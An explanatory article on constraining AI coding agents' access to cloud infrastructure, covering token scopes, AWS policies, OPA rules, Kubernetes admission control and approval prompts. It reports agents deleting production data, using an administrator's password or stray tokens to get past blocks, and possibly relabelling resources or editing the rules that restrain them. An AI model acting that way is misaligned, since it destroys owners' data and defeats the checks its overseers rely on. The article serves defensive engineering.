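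The rule the agent quoted against itself is also narrower than Crane suggests. It forbids destructive git commands, which act on a code repository, unless the user asks for them. A careful engineer would apply the same caution to a production volume, but the rule doesn't mention volumes. Crane's broader conclusion, that a prompt can't be the only safeguard, still holds.

### How the easiest choice gave the widest access

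Railway has four kinds of credential, and its *Public API* and sign-in guide for agents describe what each can access. A workspace is a group of projects, usually a team's. OAuth is a standard way to give an application limited access without sharing a password.

| Credential | What it reaches | How the user gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access, in every workspace | Choose "No workspace" on the account's token page |
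| Workspace token | One workspace | Choose that workspace on the same page |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Create it in the project's own settings |
| OAuth token | The workspaces or projects the user selects | Approve an application's request in the browser |

The "No workspace" option creates an account token, which has the broadest access, although the name suggests the narrowest. Customers also had a reason to choose it, because a common first test of a new token requests the user's name and email address from Railway, and only an account token can retrieve them. With a narrower token, the test returns "Not Authorized" with the error code `INTERNAL_SERVER_ERROR`, even though the token works for its own workspace or project.

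Replies on Railway's support forum recommended account-wide tokens both before and after the PocketOS deletion. Before it, kkeril reported in *API token doesn't work* that a token was failing, and was advised to switch to the account-wide option. Another customer, jjao, worked out in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working* that the workspace field had to stay blank, and called this slightly unintuitive. After the deletion, a customer named Weber wanted to manage scheduled jobs and monitor deployments in one project. The reply recommended the account-wide option, "No workspace", and mentioned as a benefit that the token would reach all of Weber's workspaces. A workspace token should have been enough for those tasks, though it would have needed a different test.

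A few forum threads aren't enough to establish how most customers choose a token, but they are consistent with Abdelwahab's admission that the easiest option gave too much access. Railway now warns beside the test that it works only with account tokens, and provides a separate test for each of the other two kinds of token.

OAuth allows finer control. An application can request viewer, member or admin access, and the user picks which projects to share. However, these levels apply to a whole project, which can contain both staging and production. A project token separates the two but has no viewer level. A customer who wants an agent to have read-only access to staging and no access to production therefore seems to need a separate project for each.

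### Whose identity the agent uses

Suppose the online shop wants an agent that can investigate slow databases and enlarge the orders database. The shop must first decide whether to give the agent its own identity or let it use a developer's.

An agent that uses a developer's identity can do everything the developer can. Amazon blamed an engineer's unexpectedly broad permissions for an outage involving its coding agent Kiro. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards agency NIST, says that people now commonly share their credentials with agents. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

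If the shop's agent has its own identity, it appears under its own name in the audit log. The shop can give it fewer permissions than any employee has and can switch it off without locking a developer out. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and allied agencies also advise treating each agent as a distinct identity. An executive quoted in the article says each agent should have a human owner who approves what it may access. The drawback is that someone has to maintain an extra account for each agent and remove it when the agent's work ends.

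If an agent works for several people under one powerful identity of its own, a junior developer can ask it to do things that the developer isn't allowed to do directly. To prevent this, a token can record both the agent and the person it is acting for, so that the service can allow only actions that both are permitted to take.

Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software is making a request helps remarkably little in deciding whether to allow it. Even if Railway had known for certain that the request came from Cursor, it would still have deleted the volume without a rule about agents.

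### Read-only access and credentials that expire

The shop should then start the agent with read access only and add write permissions one at a time, as specific tasks need them. Read access can still expose passwords. AWS's ready-made ReadOnlyAccess policy, for example, lets its holder open stored files as well as list them. Many companies keep their Terraform state file in that storage, and a state file can contain database passwords in plain text. An agent that can read the file can then log in to the database as an administrator, so the shop should exclude state files and stored passwords from the agent's read access.

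Write permissions are safer in a short-lived credential that the shop issues for one task. On AWS, a program outside the agent requests temporary keys for a role, a set of permissions that users and programs can take on for a limited time. The keys last between 15 minutes and 12 hours. The request can include a session policy, which can narrow the role's permissions but not widen them. The shop could therefore have one role for database work and issue keys that cover only the orders database and last for the half-hour the task should take.

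Expiry would have stopped the PocketOS agent from using a token left over from earlier domain work. But the incident took only nine seconds, and a credential that lasts half an hour leaves enough time for the same damage. Credentials therefore also need narrow permissions.

Short-lived tokens often come with a refresh token, which an application can exchange for new ones. Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour, but an application with a refresh token can replace them without asking the user again. The shop needs to guard that refresh token as carefully as a permanent key. Revoking the application's access disables the refresh token immediately, but access tokens already issued keep working for up to an hour.

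NIST also recommends tying a token to a secret key held by the program that requested it, so that a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. This helps against thefts like the one at Binance, unless the attacker also gets the key. It helps less against an agent running on the same machine as the program, because the agent may be able to read both the token and the key or have the program send the request.

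### Keeping other credentials out of reach

The PocketOS agent was working in staging and deleted something in production. Separate credentials for the two environments prevent this only if the agent can't get the production credential. Before the agent starts, the organization should search the machine for tokens and revoke any that nobody needs. NIST lists configuration files, notes and logs among the places where people leave tokens unprotected.

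Searching for credentials will miss some, so it is more reliable to run the agent in a container or virtual machine that has the project's files but not the developer's home folder, where command-line tools usually keep their sign-ins. A program outside the container can add the credential to each request as it leaves. The agent can then use the credential without reading it, though it can still misuse the access it grants.

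Convenience also works against limiting an agent's credentials. Railway tells coding agents on a user's machine to use its command-line tool because it is the most direct option. Signing in to that tool stores a session on the machine, and Railway's guide offers no way to restrict it to one project. Railway's MCP server avoids both problems.

### An upper limit, and a policy with a gap

People add permissions over time, often in a hurry, so the agent also needs a limit that stays in place when its own policy grows. Railway's *Scopes and User Consent* describes a simple one: an application may ask for admin access, but if the user is only a member, the token gets member access. On AWS, an administrator can attach a permissions boundary to the agent's role. In the usual case, the agent can then do only what all the layers allow:

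`effective permissions = role policy ∩ boundary ∩ session policy`

If someone mistakenly gives the role full administrator rights, the agent still can't go beyond the boundary. The boundary fails if the agent can edit it or take on another role that doesn't have one. For an agent that only writes code, the limit has to go on the pipeline's credential instead, since the pipeline makes the changes.

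Here is a policy the shop might give its database agent on AWS. The account number and database name are invented.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "Diagnose",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["rds:Describe*", "cloudwatch:GetMetricData"],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "EnlargeOrdersDatabase",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "rds:ModifyDBInstance",
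      "Resource": "arn:aws:rds:us-east-1:111122223333:db:shop-orders"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NeverDeleteOrGainAccess",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["rds:Delete*", "iam:*", "sts:AssumeRole"],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets the agent see the settings and load of every database in the account, but not the data inside. The second lets it modify one database, named at the end of the long identifier. The third forbids deleting databases or their snapshots, changing anyone's permissions and taking on other roles. AWS refuses whatever a policy doesn't allow, so the third statement changes nothing at first. It matters if somebody later attaches a broader policy to the same role, because a "Deny" overrides any "Allow".

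The second statement allows too much. The shop wanted the agent to change the size of the machine, but `rds:ModifyDBInstance` also lets it change many other settings, including how many days AWS keeps automatic backups. If the agent sets that number to zero, perhaps to save storage costs, AWS turns automatic backups off and deletes the existing ones. The ban on `rds:Delete*` doesn't block this because the request is a modification. Manual snapshots would survive.

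Denying the whole operation would close the gap but also stop the agent from enlarging the database. The shop could instead give the permission to a small program that accepts only a machine size from a short list, and let the agent call that program. The program takes a few hours to write and needs someone to maintain it, but it is worth the effort for a database that holds every order.

### Standards for agent identity

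Companies mostly build these arrangements themselves from parts that predate AI agents. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, wants to show how the parts fit together. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a possible demonstration project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and asked for comments. They list existing standards that might be used, including OAuth for granting access and SPIFFE, which gives running programs identities that other programs can verify. One possible use case is agents in deployment pipelines.

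The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The centre has since published a summary of them and now takes feedback continuously, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (some US government pages now write "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI"). It has not yet published its planned practice guide.

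NIST argues that companies can already issue short-lived, narrow tokens with existing standards, and that many early agent projects don't do so. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains some of those standards, is less confident. It told NIST that agents and their users expect fine-grained access decisions from systems that are still maturing. Both points seem right. The shop can limit an agent to one database today, but the backup setting in the example shows how coarse the available permissions can be.

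Newer specifications aim to define an agent's permissions more precisely. With Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, an application can request permission for a specific action, such as enlarging a particular database to a set size, where an older token might specify only "write access". Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the original permission along a chain of agents and services, so that none receives broader permission than the one before it. Both help only if the service that carries out the request checks these details.

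The standards groups haven't agreed on what an agent's identity refers to, either. Flanagan reports that at the November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, participants discussed the difference between software and one running copy of it. For the shop, "Cursor" is too broad a name to use in a rule, since every developer may have a copy running. Giving each copy and sub-agent a new name would be precise, but then nobody could write rules for those names in advance.

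### Whether narrow permissions make agents useless

Limiting an agent's permissions to what it needs is difficult because agents are useful when nobody has to plan their steps in advance. An organization that can predict every permission an agent will need could nearly write a script instead. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can set the minimum permissions for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable.

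Denying an agent access can also be dangerous. The PocketOS deletion began when a credential didn't work and the agent looked for a way around the problem. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, some restricted agents used an administrator's password to get around a block. NIST also warns that a strictly limited agent may look for forgotten credentials. If a company narrows an agent's permissions but leaves other tokens where the agent can find them, the agent may therefore search for tokens more often than before.

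People also tire of refusals. In the forum threads, customers chose the token with the broadest permissions after a narrower one failed a test. Each refusal gives a developer who has to ship something that afternoon more reason to grant the agent administrator rights.

These are good arguments against narrow permissions that a company sets once and never revises, but they are weaker if the agent can quickly get more access. SpruceID, an identity company, suggested to NIST that an agent that needs more access should send an approver a self-contained request. For the shop's agent, the request might specify which database it wants to change, why and for how long. The shop could then issue a credential for that task alone. This is a vendor's proposal with no published measurements of how well it works, and it gives people more requests to judge.

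Clear error messages would also help. An agent that receives `INTERNAL_SERVER_ERROR` when it lacks permission may conclude that the service is broken and try to repair it. A message such as "This token cannot read account details; use a workspace query" would give the agent, or its user, a safe next step.

A company can find out which permissions an agent needs by letting it work freely in staging for a few weeks and then granting the operations it used. AWS has a tool that drafts a policy from up to 90 days of a role's recorded activity. The draft will miss operations the agent needs only in rare emergencies and include any unnecessary ones it used, so someone still has to review it.

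The objection is strongest when a service fails at night, the repair needs a permission the agent lacks, and nobody is awake to grant it. The organization can approve a short list of low-risk repairs for the most likely failures in advance, as it would for a separate repair agent. For other failures, it has to choose between a longer outage and an agent that can do more damage. A shop that would lose a few orders overnight should probably accept the outage, while a hospital might reasonably give the agent broader permissions.

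## Writing rules that refuse dangerous changes automatically

Under the shop's AWS policy, the permission that let the agent enlarge the orders database also let it turn off the backups. A rule that checks the details of a change can allow the first and refuse the second. In this approach, called policy as code, engineers write rules that a program can evaluate, and the program stops any change that breaks them.

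Companies enforce such rules mainly at three points.

| Where the rule runs | What it can examine | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| On the Terraform plan, before `terraform apply` | Every planned change, with old and new settings | Changes made without Terraform, or with Terraform outside the pipeline |
| At the entrance to a Kubernetes cluster | Each request to create, change or delete something in the cluster | Reads, and requests to the cloud provider, such as one that deletes the whole cluster |
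| At the cloud provider's interface | The operation, target, sender and labels of each request | Commands sent to the database itself, and harmful operations that the rule doesn't name |

### Rules on the Terraform plan

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source program that evaluates rules written in a language called Rego. The pipeline saves Terraform's plan to a file, converts it to JSON (a text format that programs can read) and passes it to OPA before applying any changes. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, can also run these checks. According to HashiCorp's *Policy enforcement overview*, it accepts rules written for OPA, for HashiCorp's older Sentinel, or in a newer native format that needs Terraform 1.17.

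Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* tutorial scores each plan by its blast radius. Deleting a server adds 10 points and creating one adds 1. Deleting a group of servers that grows and shrinks automatically adds 100 points, and creating one adds 10. A plan passes without review if it scores below 30 and changes no access permissions. The tutorial's small plan scores 11 and passes, and its large one scores 31 and fails. A company could set a lower limit for an agent than for an engineer.

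The tutorial's rule isn't safe to copy unchanged, though. It scores changes to only those two kinds of resource, so a plan that deletes every database scores zero. The check for access permissions looks for a resource type called `aws_iam`, but Terraform's real types have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role`, so the check never finds anything. Neither mistake causes an error message. The rule also scores each plan separately, so an agent could delete ten servers by submitting five plans that each delete two.

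### A rule that protects production databases

The shop could start with something simpler and refuse any plan that deletes a production database. A plan's JSON has a list called `resource_changes`, with one entry for each resource. This invented entry, shortened, deletes the orders database:

```json
{
  "address": "aws_db_instance.orders",
  "type": "aws_db_instance",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["delete"],
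    "before": {"tags": {"environment": "production"}},
    "after": null
  }
}
```

Tags are labels that the shop attaches to its resources. A first version of the rule might read:

```rego
package shop.databases

deny contains msg if {
    some rc in input.resource_changes
    rc.type == "aws_db_instance"
    rc.change.actions == ["delete"]
    rc.change.before.tags.environment == "production"
    msg := sprintf("This plan deletes %s", [rc.address])
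}
```

OPA checks each resource and adds a message to the `deny` list if the resource is a database, is labelled "production" and is due to be deleted. The pipeline must stop if the list contains any messages, because OPA only reports the result and does not block the deletion itself.

The rule reads the label under `before` because a deleted resource has no `after` values, as HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* explains. It is easy to use `after` by mistake because rules about new settings correctly read it, including the example in HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform* that looks for firewalls open to the whole internet. A deletion rule adapted from that example would never match anything if it still read `after`, so every plan would look safe.

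The shop can now try the rule on four invented changes. The plain deletion above meets every condition, so the rule refuses it.

For the second test, an engineer turns on storage encryption, so Terraform plans to replace the database, and the list of actions becomes `["delete", "create"]`. The rule checks for a list equal to `["delete"]`, so it lets the plan through, and Terraform replaces the shop's database with an encrypted but empty one. If Terraform builds the replacement first, the list is `["create", "delete"]`. HashiCorp uses this notation so that a program can detect a deletion or either kind of replacement by searching the list for "delete", and the rule should do the same.

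In the third test, the orders database has no label at all. Rego treats a condition about a missing value as not met, so the rule allows the deletion. The repair is to reverse the burden of proof and protect every database except those with a label that marks them as disposable:

```rego
package shop.databases

deny contains msg if {
    some rc in input.resource_changes
    rc.type == "aws_db_instance"
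    "delete" in rc.change.actions
    not disposable(rc)
    msg := sprintf("This plan deletes %s", [rc.address])
}

disposable(rc) if rc.change.before.tags.environment in {"staging", "dev"}
```

This version will annoy people for a while, because it also refuses to delete old test databases that nobody ever labelled.

In the last test, the agent skips Terraform and runs `aws rds delete-db-instance`. There is no plan to check, so OPA never runs and no Rego rule can stop the deletion. The next time somebody runs Terraform, it finds the database missing and proposes to create an empty one, which the rule allows. The plan's `resource_drift` section lists changes Terraform found when it compared its records with the real resources. A second rule could raise an alarm about a deletion listed there, but only after the database is gone.

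| Invented change | First version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | Refuses | Refuses |
| Replacement to turn on encryption | Allows | Refuses |
| Deletion of an unlabelled database | Allows | Refuses |
| Deletion sent straight to AWS | Never runs | Never runs |

Running Terraform doesn't guarantee that the rules run. In a thread on HashiCorp's forum (paladin-devops, *Local Execution Mode Enforcement*), a customer's plan went through unchecked because, according to the reply, Sentinel checks don't run when a workspace is set to execute locally. A rule in a pipeline would therefore have stopped the `terraform destroy` at DataTalks.Club only if the command had gone through that pipeline.

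An engineer or agent can also use a `removed` block to make Terraform stop managing a database without deleting it, as HashiCorp's *Removing a Resource from the Terraform State Using the removed block* describes. Later plans then leave the database out, so the rule can't protect it. Code for reading plans in one of Google's public repositories has a separate action for this, "forget", which is missing from HashiCorp's own list of actions. The shop's rule should refuse "forget" actions too.

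The pipeline must also apply the same saved plan that OPA checked. If it runs `terraform apply` without that plan, Terraform makes a new one, which may contain changes OPA never checked.

According to Open Policy Agent, a Terraform plan can lack some information, such as values the provider assigns only during the apply step. This makes rules about new resources less reliable, but it matters less for deletions because Terraform already has the settings of an existing database.

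A similar rule can easily close the backup gap left by the shop's AWS policy by refusing any plan that reduces `backup_retention_period` to zero. This works as long as the agent has to go through the pipeline to change that setting.

### Refusing the request at the provider

Only AWS can stop a deletion that goes straight to AWS. Companies with several accounts can use what AWS calls a service control policy, an organisation-wide rule that limits what anyone in the chosen accounts can do, including their administrators. This statement matches the repaired Rego rule:

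```json
{
  "Sid": "ProtectDatabases",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {
      "aws:ResourceTag/environment": ["staging", "dev"]
    }
  }
}
```

If a database has no such label, the "not equals" condition counts as met and AWS refuses the request. It does so whether the request comes from Terraform, a command line or a script, so this statement would stop all four invented deletions. Google Cloud's deny policies block requests in a similar way for an organisation, folder or project.

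The plan rule is still worth having because it acts earlier. Terraform carries out a plan step by step and doesn't undo finished steps when a later one fails. If a plan removes the web servers and then the database, AWS's refusal saves the database, but the website is already down. OPA would stop the whole plan before the first step.

The AWS denial also has gaps. It doesn't apply to the organisation's management account, so no agent should work there. An agent that can change labels could relabel the database as staging and then delete it, so the shop has to restrict relabelling too. And if the agent logs in to the database and empties the orders table, AWS's control plane receives no request, so only the permissions inside the database can stop it.

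### Rules at the entrance to a Kubernetes cluster

A Kubernetes cluster applies rules to changes at its own interface, through a mechanism called admission control. After the cluster has identified the sender of a request and confirmed that they have permission, admission rules can still refuse the request before the cluster stores the change. The rules apply to requests that create, modify or delete something, but not to reads, so they can't stop an agent from reading a stored password.

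To refuse dangerous changes, companies can attach a separate program, such as Kyverno, or use the cluster's built-in rules, which Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* lists as stable since version 1.30. By default, a cluster refuses to delete three system namespaces but doesn't protect the shop's own, so the shop would write a rule that refuses to delete any namespace labelled as production.

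That rule could fail in the same way as a Terraform rule that reads `after`. *ValidatingAdmissionPolicy*, from OKD, an open-source distribution of Kubernetes, notes that the incoming object is empty when the request is a deletion, so the rule must read the label from the old object. The shop must also choose what happens if an error occurs while the cluster is checking the condition that decides whether the rule applies. With the setting "Ignore", the cluster skips the rule, and with "Fail", it refuses the request. "Fail" is safer for production, but a bug in the rule can then block an urgent repair.

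### Proving that a policy never permits an action

Four tests show how a rule handles four changes. For access policies, engineers can get a stronger result with automated reasoning, because such a policy is close to a logical formula already. The policy that the shop gave its database agent had three statements: Diagnose, EnlargeOrdersDatabase and NeverDeleteOrGainAccess. AWS allows a request if it matches at least one of the "Allow" statements and doesn't match the "Deny":

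`allowed = (Diagnose ∨ EnlargeOrdersDatabase) ∧ ¬NeverDeleteOrGainAccess`

The engineer then uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to check whether `allowed` can be true for any request with the operation `rds:DeleteDBInstance`. Every such request matches the pattern `rds:Delete*` in the "Deny" statement, so `allowed` is false whatever the database, the time or the sender's address. The solver can therefore rule out all such requests without trying each one.

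Checking a policy with a solver is most useful when the policy's wording hides what it does. For example, AWS lets people write "allow everything except changes to permissions" with the `NotAction` field. A search for the word "delete" in such a policy finds nothing, even though it allows deletions. A solver returns an example of a dangerous request the policy would allow, such as one to delete the orders database. AWS offers checks of this kind in its IAM Access Analyzer. A pipeline can use them to test whether a policy grants any action on a forbidden list, or whether a new version grants more than the old one.

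The proof covers only the question the engineer asked. The shop's policy provably never permits `rds:DeleteDBInstance`, but it still has the gap that exposes the backups. The proof also covers only one policy, so it doesn't account for a token with other permissions that the agent finds on the disk, or for a service that acts for the agent under the service's own role. AWS CloudFormation, for example, can delete a database when someone deletes the group of resources that includes it. The result holds only for the version of the policy the solver checked, so the pipeline has to repeat the check whenever somebody edits the policy.

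### Rules on an agent's tool calls

A company can also check an agent's commands before they leave the agent's environment. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes how Claude Code and Cursor do this with hooks, which run a check the company chooses before each command. A hook receives the tool's name, its arguments and often the session so far. With the session history, it could refuse all deletions once the agent has read a customer's support ticket. AWS couldn't do this because it doesn't know what the agent has read.

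Cloud providers now sell similar checks for agents that run on their platforms. In December 2025, AWS previewed a feature of its AgentCore service that checks each tool call at a gateway against rules written in Cedar, AWS's policy language. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) reports that Microsoft Foundry checks both the tool call and the tool's response, that Microsoft's Agent 365 sends calls to registered tool servers through a gateway that applies rules, and that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit decides whether to allow each tool call that reaches it.

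Toyoda and colleagues examined how many of an agent's actions reach such checks. They list 15 paths by which an agent can act, including calls to tool servers, programs it starts, direct network connections, background processes that outlive the command, and jobs it schedules for later. They also list eight control arrangements, ranging from no control, through gateways and checks inside the agent program, to a control in the operating system's kernel, the core that handles all files, processes and connections. By their analysis, a basic gateway reliably checks one of the 15 paths, and the agent program's own permission system checks five. Five paths bypass every control outside the kernel, even when several are combined.

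A test of the analysis replayed 15 fixed actions through real agent programs, with no language model involved, while a sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. A gateway and the agent program's own checks together covered all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or read credentials, took effect unchecked. A kernel control called ActPlane checked seven of those eight, missing one network message, but none of the tool calls.

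Together, the two sets of controls would apparently have missed only that one message, though Toyoda and colleagues didn't run them together. The 15 actions covered four of the 15 paths, so most of the analysis is untested. "Checked" means only that a control examined the action, and a badly written rule could still have allowed it.

Suppose an agent writes a script that deletes old cloud databases and then runs it. A hook on tool calls receives a command such as `python cleanup.py`, which looks harmless unless the hook also reads the script. The deletion request doesn't pass through a gateway for tool servers. A kernel control can detect the connection to AWS but can't read the encrypted request inside it. AWS receives the request whichever path it took, so rules that must not fail should be enforced by the provider. Rules on tool calls are still useful for stopping mistakes early and for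 using context that AWS lacks.

### When an agent edits code until it passes

A refusal can also help an agent correct its work. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested this on 70 faulty files, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes. Each broke a different rule of Checkov, an open-source scanner that finds security mistakes in infrastructure code. Three models each tried to repair every file in three ways, for a total of 630 runs. A repair counted as verified if the file was still readable and Checkov reported neither the original fault nor any new kind of fault.

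These are the shares of verified repairs for the Terraform files:

| Model | Asked to fix the file | Told which rule it broke | Told the rule, with up to two retries after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

The models almost always wrote valid code, but code can be valid without making the right repair. In one case, Sonnet had to turn on disk encryption but removed the server's public address instead. Checkov detected the error, and Sonnet's second attempt was correct. Opus repaired 17 files on its first attempt, 28 more on its second and one on its third. The Kubernetes files were easier to repair. Both Claude models repaired all of them without feedback, while Llama repaired 45% with a plain request and 100% with feedback.

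Some of the low figures understate the models' ability, because the plain request didn't say which fault to fix and a model could repair a real problem and still fail. It is less clear why the models did worse on Terraform when the prompt gave them the rule. Chauhan suspects that they focused on one resource and missed the same fault elsewhere in the file, or struggled with that prompt's strict answer format.

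Checkov supplied the test files and the feedback and scored the results, so the high figures, including Opus's 92%, measure only how often the models passed Checkov's checks. All three models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

For a live system, the larger problem is that Chauhan's framework scans files and never runs `terraform plan`. With feedback, the models did best at fixing missing encryption, where 97% of repairs passed. But turning on encryption for an existing AWS database makes Terraform replace it with an empty one. A repair can therefore pass all of Chauhan's checks and still be the change that the shop's rule has to refuse, so a pipeline needs both the scanner and a rule that checks the plan.

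Feedback can also lead an agent to work around a rule. If the agent learns that the shop's rule blocks plans that delete production databases, changing the label may be the quickest way to get a plan accepted. The rule checks the old label, so the agent can't relabel and delete a database in a single plan, but it can relabel it in one plan and delete it in the next. The shop should therefore also refuse plans that change a database's label from "production" to anything else.

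### Who can override or edit the rules

A rule restrains an agent only if the agent can't turn it off. HCP Terraform gives each rule an enforcement level, but the levels' names can be misleading. A failed "advisory" rule, the default in Sentinel, only produces a warning. According to HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels*, the only way to override a "hard mandatory" rule is to remove it. But according to HashiCorp's *Manage policies and policy sets in HCP Terraform*, a setting on a whole set of rules can let authorised users override even the hard mandatory ones. For OPA rules, the strictest level is "mandatory", and anyone with permission to manage overrides can override it. An agent that uses the identity of a developer with that permission may be able to override it too.

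An agent that can edit a rule may not need an override. HCP Terraform can load rules from a code repository, and it starts using a new version as soon as someone pushes a change. If the rules are in the same repository as the Terraform files that the agent edits, one pull request can delete the database and weaken the rule against deleting it. The shop should keep the rules in a separate repository that the agent can't write to. A service control policy is already separate, because the company manages it from an account that the agent doesn't use.

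Kubernetes had a harder version of the problem. Admission rules are themselves objects in the cluster, and ordinary admission rules don't apply to requests that change admission rules. The project's developers chose this design so that a faulty rule couldn't block its own repair. But as Kubernetes (2026) explains, anyone with enough permissions can therefore delete the rules, and the admission process can't stop them. An agent with administrator rights could remove the rule that protects the shop's namespace and then remove the namespace.

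Version 1.36 added a way round this by letting the cluster load some rules from files on its control machines. These rules can refuse changes to the other rules. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* describes the feature as alpha, the earliest test stage, and off by default. Nobody can see or change the file-based rules through the cluster's interface, so an agent with only the cluster's credentials can't tamper with them. A company with several control machines has to keep the files identical on all of them. If a file contains a mistake, the control machine won't start, because the developers preferred that to running without the expected rules.

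### What a rule cannot judge

A rule checks the action and the recorded facts about its target, not the reason for the action. Deleting the production database for a shop's French site is correct if the shop is closing that site, but the plan looks the same if an agent is deleting the database because it misread a ticket. The rule refuses the deletion in both cases, and a person has to decide whether to allow it. Missing a harmful change is worse than refusing a correct one, because a harmful change that matches no rule is not stopped.

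Many of these errors happen because people set labels once and forget them. Suppose the shop launches a gift-card service in a hurry and uses its staging database for real customers. The database is still labeled "staging", so every version of the rule allows an agent to delete it. The shop can reduce this risk by giving OPA more information than the plan contains. Open Policy Agent suggests adding the user's identity or data from AWS. The shop could also add a count of recent connections and refuse to delete any database that programs used in the past week. This would protect the gift-card database, but not an archive that the accountants open once a year.

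Instructions in a prompt can cover purposes and exceptions that are hard to express in Rego. For example, a prompt can tell an agent not to delete anything that customers might still need, which would be unworkable as a rule. Instructions also help, as they did in Anthropic's sandbox test. But the agent has to interpret them and can ignore them, as Llama 3.3 sometimes did in Shah's test with planted commands.

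Many projects seem to rely on instructions alone. Madatha examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public code projects and found that fewer than 1% declared any limits on permissions, compared with 33% of configuration files for GitHub's automated workflows. Madatha calls this finding indicative because it comes from only 31 files and a fragile search program, and some projects may set their limits elsewhere. The evidence is firmer that about 10% of the files were exact copies of files in unrelated projects, so some agents follow instructions written for a different system.

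Madatha argues that a control for a language model must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same input. This makes a rule easier to test, but it doesn't make the rule correct. The first version of the shop's rule was deterministic, and it would have allowed the encryption change every time. An enforced rule is stronger than an instruction mainly because it checks the request itself, outside the agent, so it still applies if the agent decides to ignore it.

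The shop should still tell the agent about the rule. An agent that gets an unexplained refusal may look for a way around it, as the one at PocketOS did when its credential failed. The message could read: "This plan deletes a database that isn't marked as disposable. Don't change the label. Stop and ask the database team." The rule protects the database even if the agent ignores the message, and the message may keep the agent from trying something that no rule covers.

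## Deciding which actions a person must approve

When an agent destroyed DataTalks.Club's production system in February 2026, its user was watching and could have stopped it several times. The user was Alexey Grigorev, who founded the learning community and teaches Terraform. He published his own account as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and added details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

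On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a second website to AWS. Claude advised him to keep the new project separate from the Terraform setup that ran the course platform. He combined them anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

He was working on a new computer and had left Terraform's state file on the old one, so Terraform planned to build everything a second time. The plan would create about 100 resources, when he expected five or six. By the time he noticed, Claude Code, which was running without permission prompts, was already applying the plan. He stopped it partway, but it had already created duplicates of some production resources.

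Grigorev told Claude to delete only the duplicates and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he copied an archive of his old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked the archive into the working folder, replacing the current state file with one that described production. It then proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to remove the remaining duplicates, and Grigorev let it go ahead. The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and everything else behind the course platform.

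| Moment | What Grigorev could see | What would have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Claude's advice and the small saving | Keeping the projects separate |
| The first plan | About 100 new resources instead of five or six | A pause between the plan and the apply |
| The clean-up | Claude's report that it had found the duplicates | Finishing and checking the clean-up before bringing in the archive |
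| The archive | One more file command among many | Noticing that it replaced the state file |
| The destroy | A plausible reason for the command | Reading the list of resources it would delete |

An approval prompt would have helped least when Claude unpacked the archive. Almost anyone would approve unpacking a folder they had just supplied, and doing so deleted no cloud resources. The last chance to prevent the deletion, just before the destroy command ran, was a much better time for a prompt because Terraform can list what the command will remove. Grigorev accepted the command because he believed the state file contained only the new resources, which had been true until Claude unpacked the archive.

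### Why reading a plan works, and when it fails

The command `terraform destroy` looks the same whether it will delete one test server or a whole company's infrastructure. A plan lists the effects, so a person can compare them with what they expected. Grigorev could tell that something was wrong from the number of entries alone, without reading all 100. A reviewer can therefore write down, before opening the plan, how many additions, changes and deletions they expect.

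According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and line-by-line file changes give the approver the most information, but most approval prompts in actual products show only a bare command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds uninformative prompts, such as `python3 setup.py`, in 31 of them. In 80 of the 290, the user had let actions run without a prompt.

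Plans also fail as a check if they are too long. In a plan with 300 changes, a reviewer can easily miss the one that replaces a database. Showing deletions and replacements first helps, and smaller state files keep plans shorter.

With the option `-auto-approve`, Terraform prints the plan and applies it without waiting for approval. Anyone who reads the plan and wants to stop it then has to interrupt changes that are already under way, as Grigorev did with the first apply.

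The hardest failure to notice is a plan that is accurate but based on the wrong state. The first plan at DataTalks.Club accurately listed what Terraform would do with an empty state file. It contained additions, so a reviewer who looked only for deletions might well have approved it.

A plan for the destroy command would also have been accurate, but it might have been hard to interpret. Terraform names resources after their place in the code, so a production network and a duplicate made from the same code have the same name in a plan. To tell them apart, Grigorev would have had to compare the AWS identifiers in the plan with those of the live system. The number of resources listed would have been an easier clue, since Claude had already deleted many of the duplicates.

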